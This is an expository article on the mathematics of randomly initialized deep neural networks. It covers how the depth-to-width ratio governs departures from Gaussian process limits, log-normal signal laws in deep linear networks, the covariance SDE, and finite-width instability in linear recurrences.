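# Depth-to-width ratio in deep neural networks and the limit where depth grows in proportion to width

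## Random networks and the order in which they grow

The depth-to-width ratio of a neural network is $\tau = d/n$, where the depth $d$ is the number of hidden layers and the width $n$ is the number of neurons in each. A neural network is a function built from layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum. The hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

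Training adjusts a network's weights to fit data, nearly always starting from random values, so an untrained network is a random function. Engineers study these functions because they need starting weights from which gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can make progress. Bayesian statisticians use the distribution over these functions as a prior, meaning their assumptions before seeing any data. A finite network is hard to analyse exactly, so theorists study the limit as it grows. That limit depends on whether the network grows wider, deeper or both.

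### A fully connected network at initialization

In a fully connected network every neuron in a layer receives a signal from every neuron in the layer below. Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, write such a network, for an input $x$ with $n_{\text{in}}$ entries, as

$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}\,W_0\,x, \qquad h_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell), \qquad z_{\ell+1} = \sqrt{\tfrac{c}{n}}\;W_\ell\,h_\ell, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{c}{n}}\;W_{\text{out}}\,h_d .$$

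Here $h_\ell$ is the list of $n$ activations in layer $\ell$, and $\varphi$ is the activation function, applied to each entry separately. The entries of every weight matrix $W$ are independent standard Gaussian draws. Many papers also add a random constant, called a bias, to each sum. In ReLU and tanh networks tuned to stay stable at great depth, the bias variance is zero, so omitting the biases doesn't change these networks.

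The factor $c/n$ keeps the signal at a steady size. A neuron in layer $\ell+1$ adds up $n$ terms of random sign, and without the $1/n$ the variance of that sum would grow with the width. The constant $c = 1/\mathbb{E}[\varphi(g)^2]$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian, makes up for what the activation function removes. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. On average it discards half of the squared signal, so $c = 2$. If $c$ were 10% too large in a ReLU network, the expected squared signal after 100 layers would be about 14,000 times too large. Practitioners call the $c=2$ rule He initialization, and *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) lists it, with the similar Glorot rule, among the main practical results of the theory of random networks.

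The rule controls only an average over all random draws. Any particular network can carry a signal well above or below that average.

### Given the last hidden layer, the outputs are Gaussian

Freeze every weight except those in the last matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. The activations $h_d$ are now fixed numbers, and each output is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. Such a sum is exactly Gaussian at any width. For two inputs $x^\alpha$ and $x^\beta$, the covariance of an output neuron's two values is

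$$\Phi^{\alpha\beta} = \frac{c}{n}\,\langle h_d^\alpha, h_d^\beta\rangle ,$$

the scaled inner product of the last layer's activations. The table of these numbers for all pairs of inputs is the covariance matrix $\Phi$. Different output neurons use different weights, so once $\Phi$ is known they are independent of one another, but they all share the same $\Phi$.

When the earlier weights are no longer held fixed, $\Phi$ is a random matrix, and the outputs have the distribution of $\Phi^{1/2}$ times an independent standard Gaussian vector. The hidden layers affect this distribution only through $\Phi$, so the limiting distribution of $\Phi$ determines the limiting prior, which is the distribution over outputs as the network grows. This prior is Gaussian if $\Phi$ converges to a fixed matrix, and a mixture of Gaussians, one for each value of $\Phi$, if $\Phi$ stays random.

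For a single input $\Phi$ is just a positive number, and a short calculation with two output neurons $z_1$ and $z_2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z_1^2]^2 = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2, z_2^2) = \mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

The left-hand side of the first equation is zero for a Gaussian, so the variance of $\Phi$ measures both how far an output is from Gaussian and how strongly two outputs depend on each other.

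### Infinite width at fixed depth

$\Phi$ is an average over the $n$ neurons of the last hidden layer. If those neurons were independent, the average would converge to its mean as $n$ grew, by the law of large numbers, and the outputs would become Gaussian. With one hidden layer they are independent, because each has its own weights on a fixed input. In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, points out an error in Neal's thesis, which states that two output neurons are independent because the weights going into them are. This is false at finite width, since both outputs depend on the same hidden layer.

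From the second hidden layer on, the neurons in a layer take input from the same random layer below, so they are no longer independent. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time, so that each layer is already Gaussian before the next one grows. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) lets all the layers widen together, possibly at different rates, and proves the same limit for any fixed number of layers. Hanin later extended the result to weights that are not Gaussian, by showing that the neurons in a layer depend on each other weakly enough for the law of large numbers to still hold.

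In all three versions the covariance stops being random and follows a deterministic rule from layer to layer:

$$K_{\ell+1}^{\alpha\beta} = c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(u)\varphi(v)\big], \qquad (u,v)\ \text{Gaussian with covariance } K_\ell .$$

A computer can iterate this rule, and Bayesian prediction then takes only matrix algebra, with no network to train. Lee and colleagues found that, on two standard image-recognition datasets, the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks got wider. Matthews and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with exact Bayesian inference in finite networks and saw close agreement on five of six datasets, though the inference required so much computation that they used only small networks and datasets. The result is still the standard starting point for accounts of wide networks, including the one in *Deep Learning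 Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

### Why depth undoes the result

The theorem holds the depth fixed, and how much that matters shows up in a count of the noise. Take one input and a ReLU network, and follow the squared size of the signal, $q_\ell = \frac{c}{n}|h_\ell|^2$, whose value at the last layer is $\Phi$. Because ReLU scales with its argument, each layer multiplies this quantity by an average over $n$ fresh Gaussian draws:

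$$q_{\ell+1} = q_\ell \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c\,\varphi(g_i)^2 = q_\ell\Big(1 + \frac{R_\ell}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

The term $R_\ell$ has mean zero and a variance $\sigma^2$ that does not shrink with $n$; for ReLU it is 5. One layer therefore adds noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$ to the logarithm of the signal. The noise in different layers is independent, so the variances add, and after $d$ layers the total is about

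$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\,\tau .$$

By the law of large numbers, each layer's random contribution vanishes as the width $n$ grows, but the sum of these contributions does not vanish if the depth $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. At width 1,000, a single ReLU layer changes the squared size of the signal by about 7%. Ten layers produce a standard deviation of 0.22 in the logarithm of this quantity, and a thousand layers produce 2.2, so two networks with the same architecture and initialization scheme can easily differ tenfold in the squared size of their signal. The Gaussian process describes the network well only when $d$ is much smaller than $n$.

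When layers differ in width, the sum $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$ replaces $d/n$, where $n_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$. A single narrow layer can dominate this sum. Ten layers of width 1,000 contribute 0.01 in total, while one layer of width 10 contributes 0.1.

The dependence on $d/n$ is not specific to ReLU. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, derived a recursion for general activation functions. At leading order, the variance of $\Phi$ after one more layer is the old variance times a factor $\chi^2$, plus a new term of order $1/n$. In networks tuned so that the signal neither grows nor vanishes with depth, $\chi$ is 1 or tends to 1, and the new terms add up. The variance of $\Phi$, relative to its squared mean, is then about $5\,d/n$ for ReLU and $\tfrac{2}{3}\,d/n$ for tanh and similar activations. At the same depth and width,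 the relative variance is therefore several times smaller for a tanh network. Hanin calls $d/n$ the effective depth.

The argument no longer holds if $\chi$ stays below 1 in the recursion, because each layer then damps the noise it inherits and the total remains of order $1/n$ at any depth. This exception has little practical use, because plain deep networks outside the tuned setting are generally too unstable for gradient descent to train.

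Recent convergence bounds are consistent with the count. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, bounds the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit by a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ at fixed depth. In a few cases with Gaussian weights, including ReLU at a single input, the bound improves to order $d/n$. For general weights and activation functions, Celli's result allows depth to grow only as fast as $(\log n)^{1/3}$, far slower than the rate expected from the count, and Celli acknowledges that this is not sharp.

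### Limits one after the other, and limits together

A network's depth $d$ and width $n$ can go to infinity in several ways. In a sequential limit, one goes to infinity before the other, and most of the theory takes the width to infinity first. In the proportional limit, both go to infinity together while $d/n$ tends to a fixed positive number $\tau$.

*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) shows that, in a network with no activation function, the limit depends on how depth and width grow. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the logarithm of the squared signal tends to zero, and increasing the depth afterwards doesn't change this. If the width is fixed and the depth grows, the logarithm diverges in proportion to the depth. If the two grow in proportion, it converges to a Gaussian random variable whose variance is proportional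 to $\tau$.

*Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) defines two senses in which width and depth limits can commute. They commute in the weak sense if taking one limit after the other gives the same result in either order, and in the strong sense if the quantity converges to the same limit whenever both dimensions go to infinity, however fast each one grows. The weak sense covers only the extremes where one dimension is much larger than the other, and leaves out networks whose depth and width are comparable. When the limits commute in the strong sense, a calculation that sends the width to infinity first, which is usually easier, is also valid for networks of any large shape. When they do not, a rule worked out for wide, shallow networks may fail for deep ones. Hayou shows that the limits for $\Phi$ do not commute in plain fully connected networks, but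 do in certain residual networks, which add each layer's output to an unchanged copy of its input.

Signal propagation studies these questions layer by layer. It tracks the size of the signal, which should neither explode nor vanish, and the correlation $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between a layer's activations for two different inputs. The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the squared sizes, and $\rho$ is an off-diagonal entry divided by the two sizes. If $\rho$ drifts to 1 with depth, the network sends all inputs to nearly the same place and no longer distinguishes them. In a plain ReLU network, this correlation collapse happens in both the width-first and the proportional limit. Signal propagation also tracks the gradient, which training uses to update each weight. Training is unstable when gradients are tiny for some weights and huge for others. Hanin proves, for a simplified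 version of this problem in tanh-like networks, that it occurs exactly when $d/n$ is large.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, account for depth without fixing the ratio. They start from infinite width and add corrections in powers of $1/n$. A correction of order $1/n^k$ often grows like $d^k$, so the expansion is effectively in powers of $\tau$. The proportional limit keeps all of these powers, but the first correction suffices when $\tau$ is small, which Roberts and Yaida expect for most networks in use. They call a network overly deep when $\tau$ is well above 1, and consider it too variable from one random draw to the next for any simple description.

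### What theorists gain from a fixed ratio

The most immediate benefit of the proportional limit is more accurate predictions. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, simulated ReLU residual networks of width 100 and compared the size of their outputs with the predictions of both limits. The infinite-width prediction was far off at $d/n = 1$, and the two predictions already differed visibly at $d/n = 0.1$, a network of ten layers. The proportional limit matched the simulations closely at both ratios. Li, Nica and Roy (2023) found similar agreement for the correlation between two inputs in fully connected networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons. All of these networks were untrained, so the simulations show that the limit is accurate at initialization but not how well it predicts the results of training.

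The proportional limit also keeps two features of real networks that a Gaussian process erases: $\Phi$ stays random, and the output neurons stay dependent. The formulas above show how strong the dependence can be. Writing $m = \mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Phi]^2$, the correlation between the squares of two outputs is

$$\frac{m-1}{3m-1},$$

which is zero when $\Phi$ is fixed and rises towards one third as $\Phi$ becomes more variable. In their residual networks Li and colleagues observed this rise as $d/n$ increased, where the infinite-width theory predicts zero throughout. An untrained deep network thus tends to give outputs that are all large together or all small together.

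The proportional limit is also useful for studying how networks learn. The neural tangent kernel measures how a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. At infinite width and fixed depth, with the scaling used here, this kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights and stays constant during training, so the network behaves like a linear model and its internal representations do not adapt to the data. In the proportional limit, the kernel is random and its rate of change at the start of training is not zero, so feature learning becomes possible. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates also allow feature learning at infinite width and fixed depth, but they leave out the noise that builds up from layer to layer as depth grows.

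## Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a fully connected network with no activation function, so $\varphi(x)=x$ and the constant $c$ is 1. Its output is a product of random matrices applied to the input:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}\,n^{d}}}\; W_{\text{out}}\,W_{d-1}\cdots W_1\,W_0\,x .$$

A single layer can compute any function that a deep linear network can, because a product of matrices is a matrix. Depth still changes the distribution of the random function at initialization, and theorists can calculate that change exactly because the network has no activation function.

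### One input: a product of chi-squared factors

Let $\Phi_\ell = |h_\ell|^2/n$ be the squared size of the signal in layer $\ell$, with $\Phi_0 = |x|^2/n_{\text{in}}$ for the input. Given $h_\ell$, the $n$ neurons of the next layer are independent Gaussians of variance $\Phi_\ell$, and the average of their squares is

$$\Phi_{\ell+1} = \Phi_\ell\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2 = \Phi_\ell\cdot\frac{\chi^2_n}{n}.$$

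The $g_i$ are standard Gaussians, and $\chi^2_n$, a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom, is the sum of their squares. The new factor has the same distribution whatever $h_\ell$ was, so the factors from different layers are independent. For an input scaled so that $\Phi_0=1$, the last hidden layer has

$$\Phi = \prod_{\ell=1}^{d} X_\ell, \qquad X_\ell \ \text{independent copies of}\ \chi^2_n/n .$$

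Each factor has mean 1 and variance $2/n$. For a number close to 1, $\log X \approx (X-1) - \tfrac12 (X-1)^2$, so $\log X_\ell$ has mean about $-1/n$ and variance about $2/n$. Adding $d$ of these terms and applying the central limit theorem gives

$$\log\Phi \;\to\; \mathcal N(-\tau,\,2\tau) \qquad\text{as } d,n\to\infty \text{ with } d/n\to\tau .$$

Hanin and Nica use this product as their exactly solvable example and prove that a log-normal law with different constants also holds for ReLU networks and for non-Gaussian weights.

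The mean of $\Phi$ is exactly 1 at every depth, because the factors are independent and each has mean 1, but the median is $e^{-\tau}$. An output neuron is $\sqrt{\Phi}$ times a standard Gaussian, so its kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared second moment) tends to $3\,\mathbb E[\Phi^2] = 3e^{2\tau}$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

| $\tau$ | Median of $\Phi$ | Middle 90% of draws of $\Phi$ | Kurtosis of an output | Correlation between the squares of two outputs |
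|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.78 to 1.25 | 3.06 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.43 to 1.89 | 3.66 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.036 to 3.77 | 22.2 | 0.30 |

At $\tau = 0.01$ (for example, 10 layers of 1,000 neurons), the Gaussian description of a single output is nearly right, though the squared signal still varies by around 14% between draws. At $\tau = 1$ the Gaussian description fails badly, and only about a quarter of networks have a squared signal above the mean of 1.

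These limiting values are accurate even for small networks. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact kurtosis for a linear network with one output, $3(1+2/n)^d$. The kurtosis is 18.6 for 10 layers of 10 neurons and 21.7 for 100 layers of 100 neurons, compared with 22.2 in the limit.

The kurtosis at large $\tau$ mostly reflects a few extreme networks. At $\tau=1$, half of $\mathbb E[\Phi^2]$ comes from networks with $\Phi$ above 20, and only about one network in 430 exceeds that value. A simulation with a few hundred random draws will therefore usually underestimate the fourth moment, even though it reproduces the bulk of the distribution well. The median and the spread of $\log\Phi$ describe a typical network better than the kurtosis does.

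### The order of the limits

The width-first and depth-first limits disagree because of the chi-squared product. If the width goes to infinity first, every factor $\chi^2_n/n$ tends to 1, so $\Phi$ tends to 1 at any fixed depth.

When the width is fixed and the depth grows, $\Phi$ tends to zero with probability 1. Its logarithm is a sum of $d$ independent, identically distributed terms. Each term has a negative mean, because the mean of a logarithm is less than the logarithm of the mean, which here is $\log 1 = 0$. By the law of large numbers, the sum goes to minus infinity at a rate of about $1/n$ per layer. The 2018 preprint of Hanin and Nica prints this limit of the logarithm as plus infinity, but the chi-squared formula gives minus infinity.

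The mean of $\Phi$ is 1 at every finite depth, even though the signal dies out in almost every network as depth grows. For networks with 1,000 layers of 100 neurons, $\tau = 10$ and the median of $\Phi$ is about 0.00005. $\Phi$ exceeds 1 in about one network in 80, and half of its mean comes from the roughly four networks in a million where it exceeds 20,000.

In the proportional limit, the log-normal distribution narrows to the constant 1 as $\tau\to0$, which matches the result of taking width to infinity first. As $\tau\to\infty$, it concentrates near zero, which matches the result of taking depth to infinity first.

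Other properties of the matrix product do not depend on whether width or depth goes to infinity first. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. If $s$ is a singular value of a product of $d$ matrices, $s^{1/d}$ is the average stretch per layer. Hanin and Nica cite earlier work showing that the overall distribution of these per-layer stretches tends to the same triangular law in either order, with density $2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The order does affect the fluctuations of the largest singular values.

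Ahn (2022), in *Extremal Singular Values of Random Matrix Products and Brownian Motion on GL(N,C)*, describes those fluctuations for a broad class of complex random matrices when depth and width grow in proportion. From layer to layer, the logarithms of the largest squared singular values behave like random paths that never cross and have evenly spaced drifts. The behaviour on either side of this regime is also known for products of complex Gaussian matrices. When depth is much larger than width, the drifts dominate and the logarithms become evenly spaced, a pattern called a picket fence. When width is much larger, the logarithms fluctuate like the largest eigenvalues of a single random Hermitian matrix. Ahn's proof for the proportional case allows non-Gaussian matrices but requires complex entries and singular values bounded away from zero. The paper leaves the result for real matrices,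 which neural networks normally use, as a conjecture.

### The layer recursion as a stochastic differential equation

The product formula is special to a single input in a linear network. Li, Nica and Roy developed a method that does not need an exact formula, and Li, in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, introduces it with the same one-input network. The recursion above has the form

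$$\Phi_{\ell+1} = \Phi_\ell + \frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt n}\,\Phi_\ell\,\xi_\ell ,$$

where $\xi_\ell$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A standard way to simulate an equation with continuous random noise is to advance it in small time steps, adding at each step a random shock whose variance is proportional to the length of the step. The recursion is exactly such a simulation, with steps of length $1/n$, of the stochastic differential equation

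$$d\Phi_t = \sqrt2\,\Phi_t\,dB_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. A network of $d$ layers takes $d$ steps, so the equation runs from time 0 to time $d/n=\tau$. In this picture the depth-to-width ratio is the length of time for which the noise acts. Doubling the width halves each step, and the network then needs twice as many layers to reach the same time.

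Solving the equation recovers the log-normal law. The ordinary chain rule would give $d\log\Phi = \sqrt2\,dB$, but random shocks need a correction. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a quantity 1% lower, and the logarithm accumulates such losses at a steady rate. Itô's formula, the chain rule for stochastic equations, supplies the missing term:

$$d\log\Phi_t = -\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_t, \qquad \log\Phi_\tau \sim \mathcal N(-\tau,2\tau).$$

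The method requires only the mean and variance of the change from one layer to the next, given the current state. The exact distribution of $\xi_\ell$ does not matter, because many small independent shocks add up to Brownian motion. A variance of order $1/n$ becomes the noise in the equation, and a mean change of order $1/n$ becomes a drift. If the mean change per layer is larger than that, the total over $\tau n$ layers grows without bound or the quantity settles at a fixed point almost at once, and no such equation exists for the unmodified network. An activation function must therefore alter the signal by only about $1/n$ per layer to appear in the limit as a finite drift.

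### Several inputs

For $m$ inputs, the state is the covariance matrix $\Phi_\ell$ of layer $\ell$. Given $\Phi_\ell$, the $n$ neurons of the next layer are independent, and each takes jointly Gaussian values $g^1, \dots, g^m$ on the $m$ inputs, with covariance $\Phi_\ell$. The new entry $\Phi_{\ell+1}^{\alpha\beta}$ is the average of $g^\alpha g^\beta$ over these neurons. Its conditional mean is $\Phi_\ell^{\alpha\beta}$, so there is no drift.

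The noise depends on fourth moments of Gaussians, which Wick's formula expresses through covariances by summing over the three ways to pair up four variables:

$$\mathbb E[g^\alpha g^\beta g^\gamma g^\delta] = \Phi^{\alpha\beta}\Phi^{\gamma\delta} + \Phi^{\alpha\gamma}\Phi^{\beta\delta} + \Phi^{\alpha\delta}\Phi^{\beta\gamma}.$$

Subtracting the product of the means removes the first term, and averaging over $n$ neurons divides the rest by $n$. The tutorial notes *Proportional Scaling Limit* carry out this calculation and arrive at the covariance SDE for linear networks,

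$$d\Phi_t = \Sigma(\Phi_t)^{1/2}\,dB_t, \qquad \Sigma(\Phi)^{\alpha\beta,\gamma\delta} = \Phi^{\beta\gamma}\Phi^{\alpha\delta} + \Phi^{\beta\delta}\Phi^{\alpha\gamma},$$

which starts from $\Phi_0^{\alpha\beta} = \langle x^\alpha,x^\beta\rangle/n_{\text{in}}$ and runs for time $\tau$. Here $\Phi$ stands for the list of its $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries. Setting $m=1$ gives $\Sigma = 2\Phi^2$ and returns the one-input equation.

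In the width-first limit the covariance matrix of a linear network keeps its initial value at every layer, so the angle between two inputs never changes. In the proportional limit the angle moves, and the covariance SDE shows how. Take two inputs with correlation $\rho = \Phi^{12}/\sqrt{\Phi^{11}\Phi^{22}}$. Rescaling either input leaves $\rho$ alone, so at any given moment one may assume $\Phi^{11}=\Phi^{22}=1$ and $\Phi^{12}=\rho$. The formula for $\Sigma$ then gives these rates of variance and covariance:

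- $\Phi^{11}$ and $\Phi^{22}$ each have variance 2, and their covariance is $2\rho^2$;
- $\Phi^{12}$ has variance $1+\rho^2$, and its covariance with $\Phi^{11}$ or $\Phi^{22}$ is $2\rho$.

Expanding $\rho$ to second order in small changes of the three entries, the second-order terms add up to a drift of

$$\tfrac38\rho\,(2+2) + \tfrac14\rho\,(2\rho^2) - \tfrac12(2\rho+2\rho) = -\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2).$$

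The first-order terms have variance $1-2\rho^2+\rho^4 = (1-\rho^2)^2$. Hence

$$d\rho = -\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\,dt + (1-\rho^2)\,dB_t .$$

The drift in this equation pulls $\rho$ towards zero, which seems to suggest that inputs become less alike. But the noise weakens as $\rho$ approaches $1$ or $-1$, so a correlation that wanders close to either end tends to get stuck there. The function $\operatorname{artanh}$, which stretches the interval from $-1$ to $1$ over the whole real line, makes the noise uniform. Its first derivative is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ and its second is $2\rho/(1-\rho^2)^2$, and Itô's formula gives

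$$d\,\operatorname{artanh}\rho = \tfrac12\rho\,dt + dB_t .$$

The drift now pushes $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$ away from zero, at a rate close to $\tfrac12$ per unit of time once $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$ is far from zero. This eventually outweighs the noise, whose spread grows only like $\sqrt{\tau}$. So $\rho$ converges to $1$ or $-1$, and the gap $1-|\rho|$ typically shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$. Even without a nonlinearity, a very deep network sends any two inputs to nearly the same direction or nearly opposite directions.

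The probability of each outcome can be found from a network with one output neuron. Its output is a linear function of the input, and the coefficient vector points in a uniformly random direction because the first weight matrix is Gaussian. Two inputs at an angle $\theta$ therefore receive outputs of the same sign with probability $1-\theta/\pi$ at any depth. In the limit of large $\tau$, the two inputs are either aligned, so their outputs have the same sign, or opposed, so their outputs have different signs. The probability of alignment must then also be $1-\theta/\pi$. For example, it is 1/2 for inputs that start at right angles and 2/3 for inputs that start 60 degrees apart.

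The effect is noticeable even at $\tau=0.1$, where the last-layer correlation between two orthogonal inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.3. Infinite-width theory predicts exactly zero. Li shows that the eigenvalues of $\Phi$ repel one another in the same way when there are more inputs, so the largest one increasingly dominates.

The mechanism is the same as for Ahn's picket fence. Each random matrix stretches some directions slightly more than others, and over many layers the most stretched direction outgrows the rest. The product becomes approximately rank one, so its output depends almost entirely on one input direction and lies nearly along one output direction.

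### The limiting prior

For one input and one output, the limiting prior is the distribution of $\sqrt{\Phi}\,g$ with $\Phi$ log-normal and $g$ an independent standard Gaussian. Noci and colleagues computed its moments as the limit of exact finite-width formulas. For an input with $\Phi_0=1$,

$$\mathbb E\big[z^{2k}\big] \;\to\; e^{\tau k(k-1)}\,(2k-1)!!, \qquad (2k-1)!! = (2k-1)(2k-3)\cdots 3\cdot1 .$$

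The first factor is the contribution of depth, and the second is the corresponding moment of a standard Gaussian. For $k=1$ the first factor equals 1, so the variance of the output does not depend on $\tau$. From the fourth moment on, this factor grows quickly, like $e^{\tau k^2}$ for large $k$.

Convergence of all the moments does not by itself prove convergence of the distribution, as Noci and colleagues point out in the ReLU case, because different distributions, such as the log-normal and others, can share every moment. In the linear case, the chi-squared product avoids this problem because the central limit theorem gives the limiting distribution of $\log\Phi$ directly, and the distribution of $\sqrt{\Phi}\,g$ follows.

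With several inputs and $D$ output neurons, there are two ways to write the prior as a mixture of Gaussians. One is to condition on the last hidden layer, and the random matrix in that mixture is $\Phi$, which has as many rows as there are inputs. The other is to freeze every weight except those in the first matrix, $W_0$. Let $A$ be the scaled product of all the later matrices, which has $D$ rows. The outputs are again Gaussian, and the covariance between output $i$ on input $x^\alpha$ and output $j$ on input $x^\beta$ is

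$$\frac{\langle x^\alpha,x^\beta\rangle}{n_{\text{in}}}\;Q_{ij}, \qquad Q = AA^{\top}.$$

*Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution of $Q$ at any finite width, provided every hidden layer has more than $D$ neurons. It constructs $Q$ from $d$ independent random $D\times D$ matrices, one per hidden layer, each with a Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the chi-squared. The widths enter only as parameters of these Wishart distributions. The randomness that makes the prior non-Gaussian is contained in a $D\times D$ matrix, where $D$ is the number of outputs, however many inputs there are.

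Bassetti, Ladelli and Rotondo, in *Proportional infinite-width infinite-depth limit for deep linear neural networks* (2024), build on this representation and rigorously characterize the proportional limit for any finite set of inputs and any fixed number of outputs. As $d/n\to0$, the prior converges to a Gaussian and the network becomes a random linear map with independent Gaussian coefficients. When $d/n$ tends to a positive $\tau$, the prior converges to a nondegenerate mixture of Gaussians.

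The covariance SDE gives a concrete description of the mixing matrix. $Q$ gathers one factor per layer in the same way as $\Phi$ does, so in the limit it follows the same equation, starting from the $D\times D$ identity matrix and running for time $\tau$. With a single output, $Q$ is one log-normal number, and the network computes

$$f(x) = \sqrt{Q}\;\frac{\langle g,x\rangle}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}, \qquad g \ \text{a vector of independent standard Gaussians}.$$

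Depth therefore only multiplies the whole function by a random scale. A fixed set of outputs from one such network looks exactly like a draw from a Gaussian process with unknown overall variance.

With two or more outputs, the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ also acquire noise, starting from zero, so two outputs of the same network become correlated or anticorrelated as functions of the input. Their correlation obeys the $\operatorname{artanh}$ equation above, starting from $\rho=0$. At large $\tau$ every output is nearly a multiple of one common function. Averaged over networks, two outputs are still uncorrelated, because positive and negative values of $Q_{12}$ are equally likely, but they are not independent. Widening the network at fixed depth removes the dependence, because $Q$ then concentrates on the identity.

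In Bayesian prediction under the Gaussian limit, the outputs are independent, so observing the correct values of one provides no information about another. Bassetti, Ladelli and Rotondo give this limitation as a motivation for studying the proportional limit. Under the mixture, data on one output changes the distribution of $Q$ and so the prediction for the others.

For a deep linear network with Gaussian weights, Celli bounds the distance between the outputs on any finite set of inputs and their Gaussian limit by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/n}$. The square root is probably pessimistic. At fixed depth, other results that Celli reviews give a rate of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The kurtosis of the output on a single input also exceeds 3 by about $6\,d/n$, which suggests a deviation proportional to $d/n$.

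### One matrix applied many times

All of these calculations assume independent weights in every layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weight matrix at each step, so sequence length corresponds to depth. In the simplest linear version, which receives an input only at the start, the state after $k$ steps is $W^k x$. Linear recurrences are used again in models for long sequences, such as linear recurrent units and state-space models, which researchers develop as alternatives to transformers to reduce the computation required.

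At infinite width, reusing the matrix makes no difference to the size of the signal. Seleznova, in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, asks how many steps a network of finite width can take before this prediction fails. For weights that are independent complex Gaussians of variance $1/n$, the infinite-width theory predicts that the expected squared signal stays at its initial value forever. Seleznova derives the exact value at every width, relative to that initial value:

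$$\frac{n}{(k+1)(k+2)}\left[\prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1+\frac jn\Big) - \prod_{j=0}^{k+1}\Big(1-\frac jn\Big)\right] = 1 + \frac{k^4}{24\,n^2} + \dots$$

The expansion on the right, which keeps the leading term for long sequences, shows the scale at which trouble starts. The correction is negligible while $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When $k = c\sqrt n$ for a fixed number $c$ (here the sequence length in units of $\sqrt n$), the expected signal tends to

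$$\frac{2}{c^2}\,\sinh\!\Big(\frac{c^2}{2}\Big),$$

and when $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$ it explodes, at first roughly like $\frac{n}{k^2}\,e^{k^2/2n}$. At width 10,000, the squared signal is on average 4% too large after 100 steps, 1.8 times too large after 200, about 10 times after 300 and about 177 times after 400.

A feedforward network with 400 independent layers of the same width has $\tau = 0.04$. Its expected squared signal is exactly right, and the logarithm of the signal has a standard deviation of only 0.28. Reusing the matrix thus makes finite-width effects appear at a length of order $\sqrt n$ instead of a depth of order $n$. It also shifts the average, whereas independent layers only widen the spread around it.

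The difference arises because independent layers each amplify a different random direction, and these effects largely cancel, whereas a single repeated matrix amplifies the same directions at every step. At large width, nearly all of that matrix's eigenvalues lie within the circle of radius 1, but the largest lie slightly outside it, and this small excess compounds with each multiplication. Bar and colleagues had used this eigenvalue argument in 2025 to show that the signal explodes when the number of steps is much larger than $\sqrt n$. Seleznova's formula establishes that $\sqrt n$ is the exact threshold and gives the shape of the transition.

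A linear recurrent unit adds a new input to the signal at each step, $h_t = Wh_{t-1}+x_t$. If the inputs have unit variance and are independent of the weights, infinite-width theory predicts that the expected squared size after $t$ steps is $t+1$. This is accurate for $t$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$, but at $t = 3\sqrt n$ the true value is about 2.2 times the prediction, and the ratio then grows exponentially in $t^2/n$. In the simpler network without new inputs, gradients grow backwards through the steps by the same factors as the signal grows forwards, so training faces the same instability.

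A recurrence 4,096 neurons wide reaches the $\sqrt n$ threshold after 64 steps, which is short compared with the sequences these models are meant for. Seleznova's theorem applies to the standard initialization, with independent random entries of variance $1/n$ (the Glorot rule for square matrices), and explains why this initialization tends to become unstable on long sequences. Designers of recurrent models can avoid the explosion by choosing the weights differently, and several modern architectures start from specially structured matrices that the theorem does not cover.

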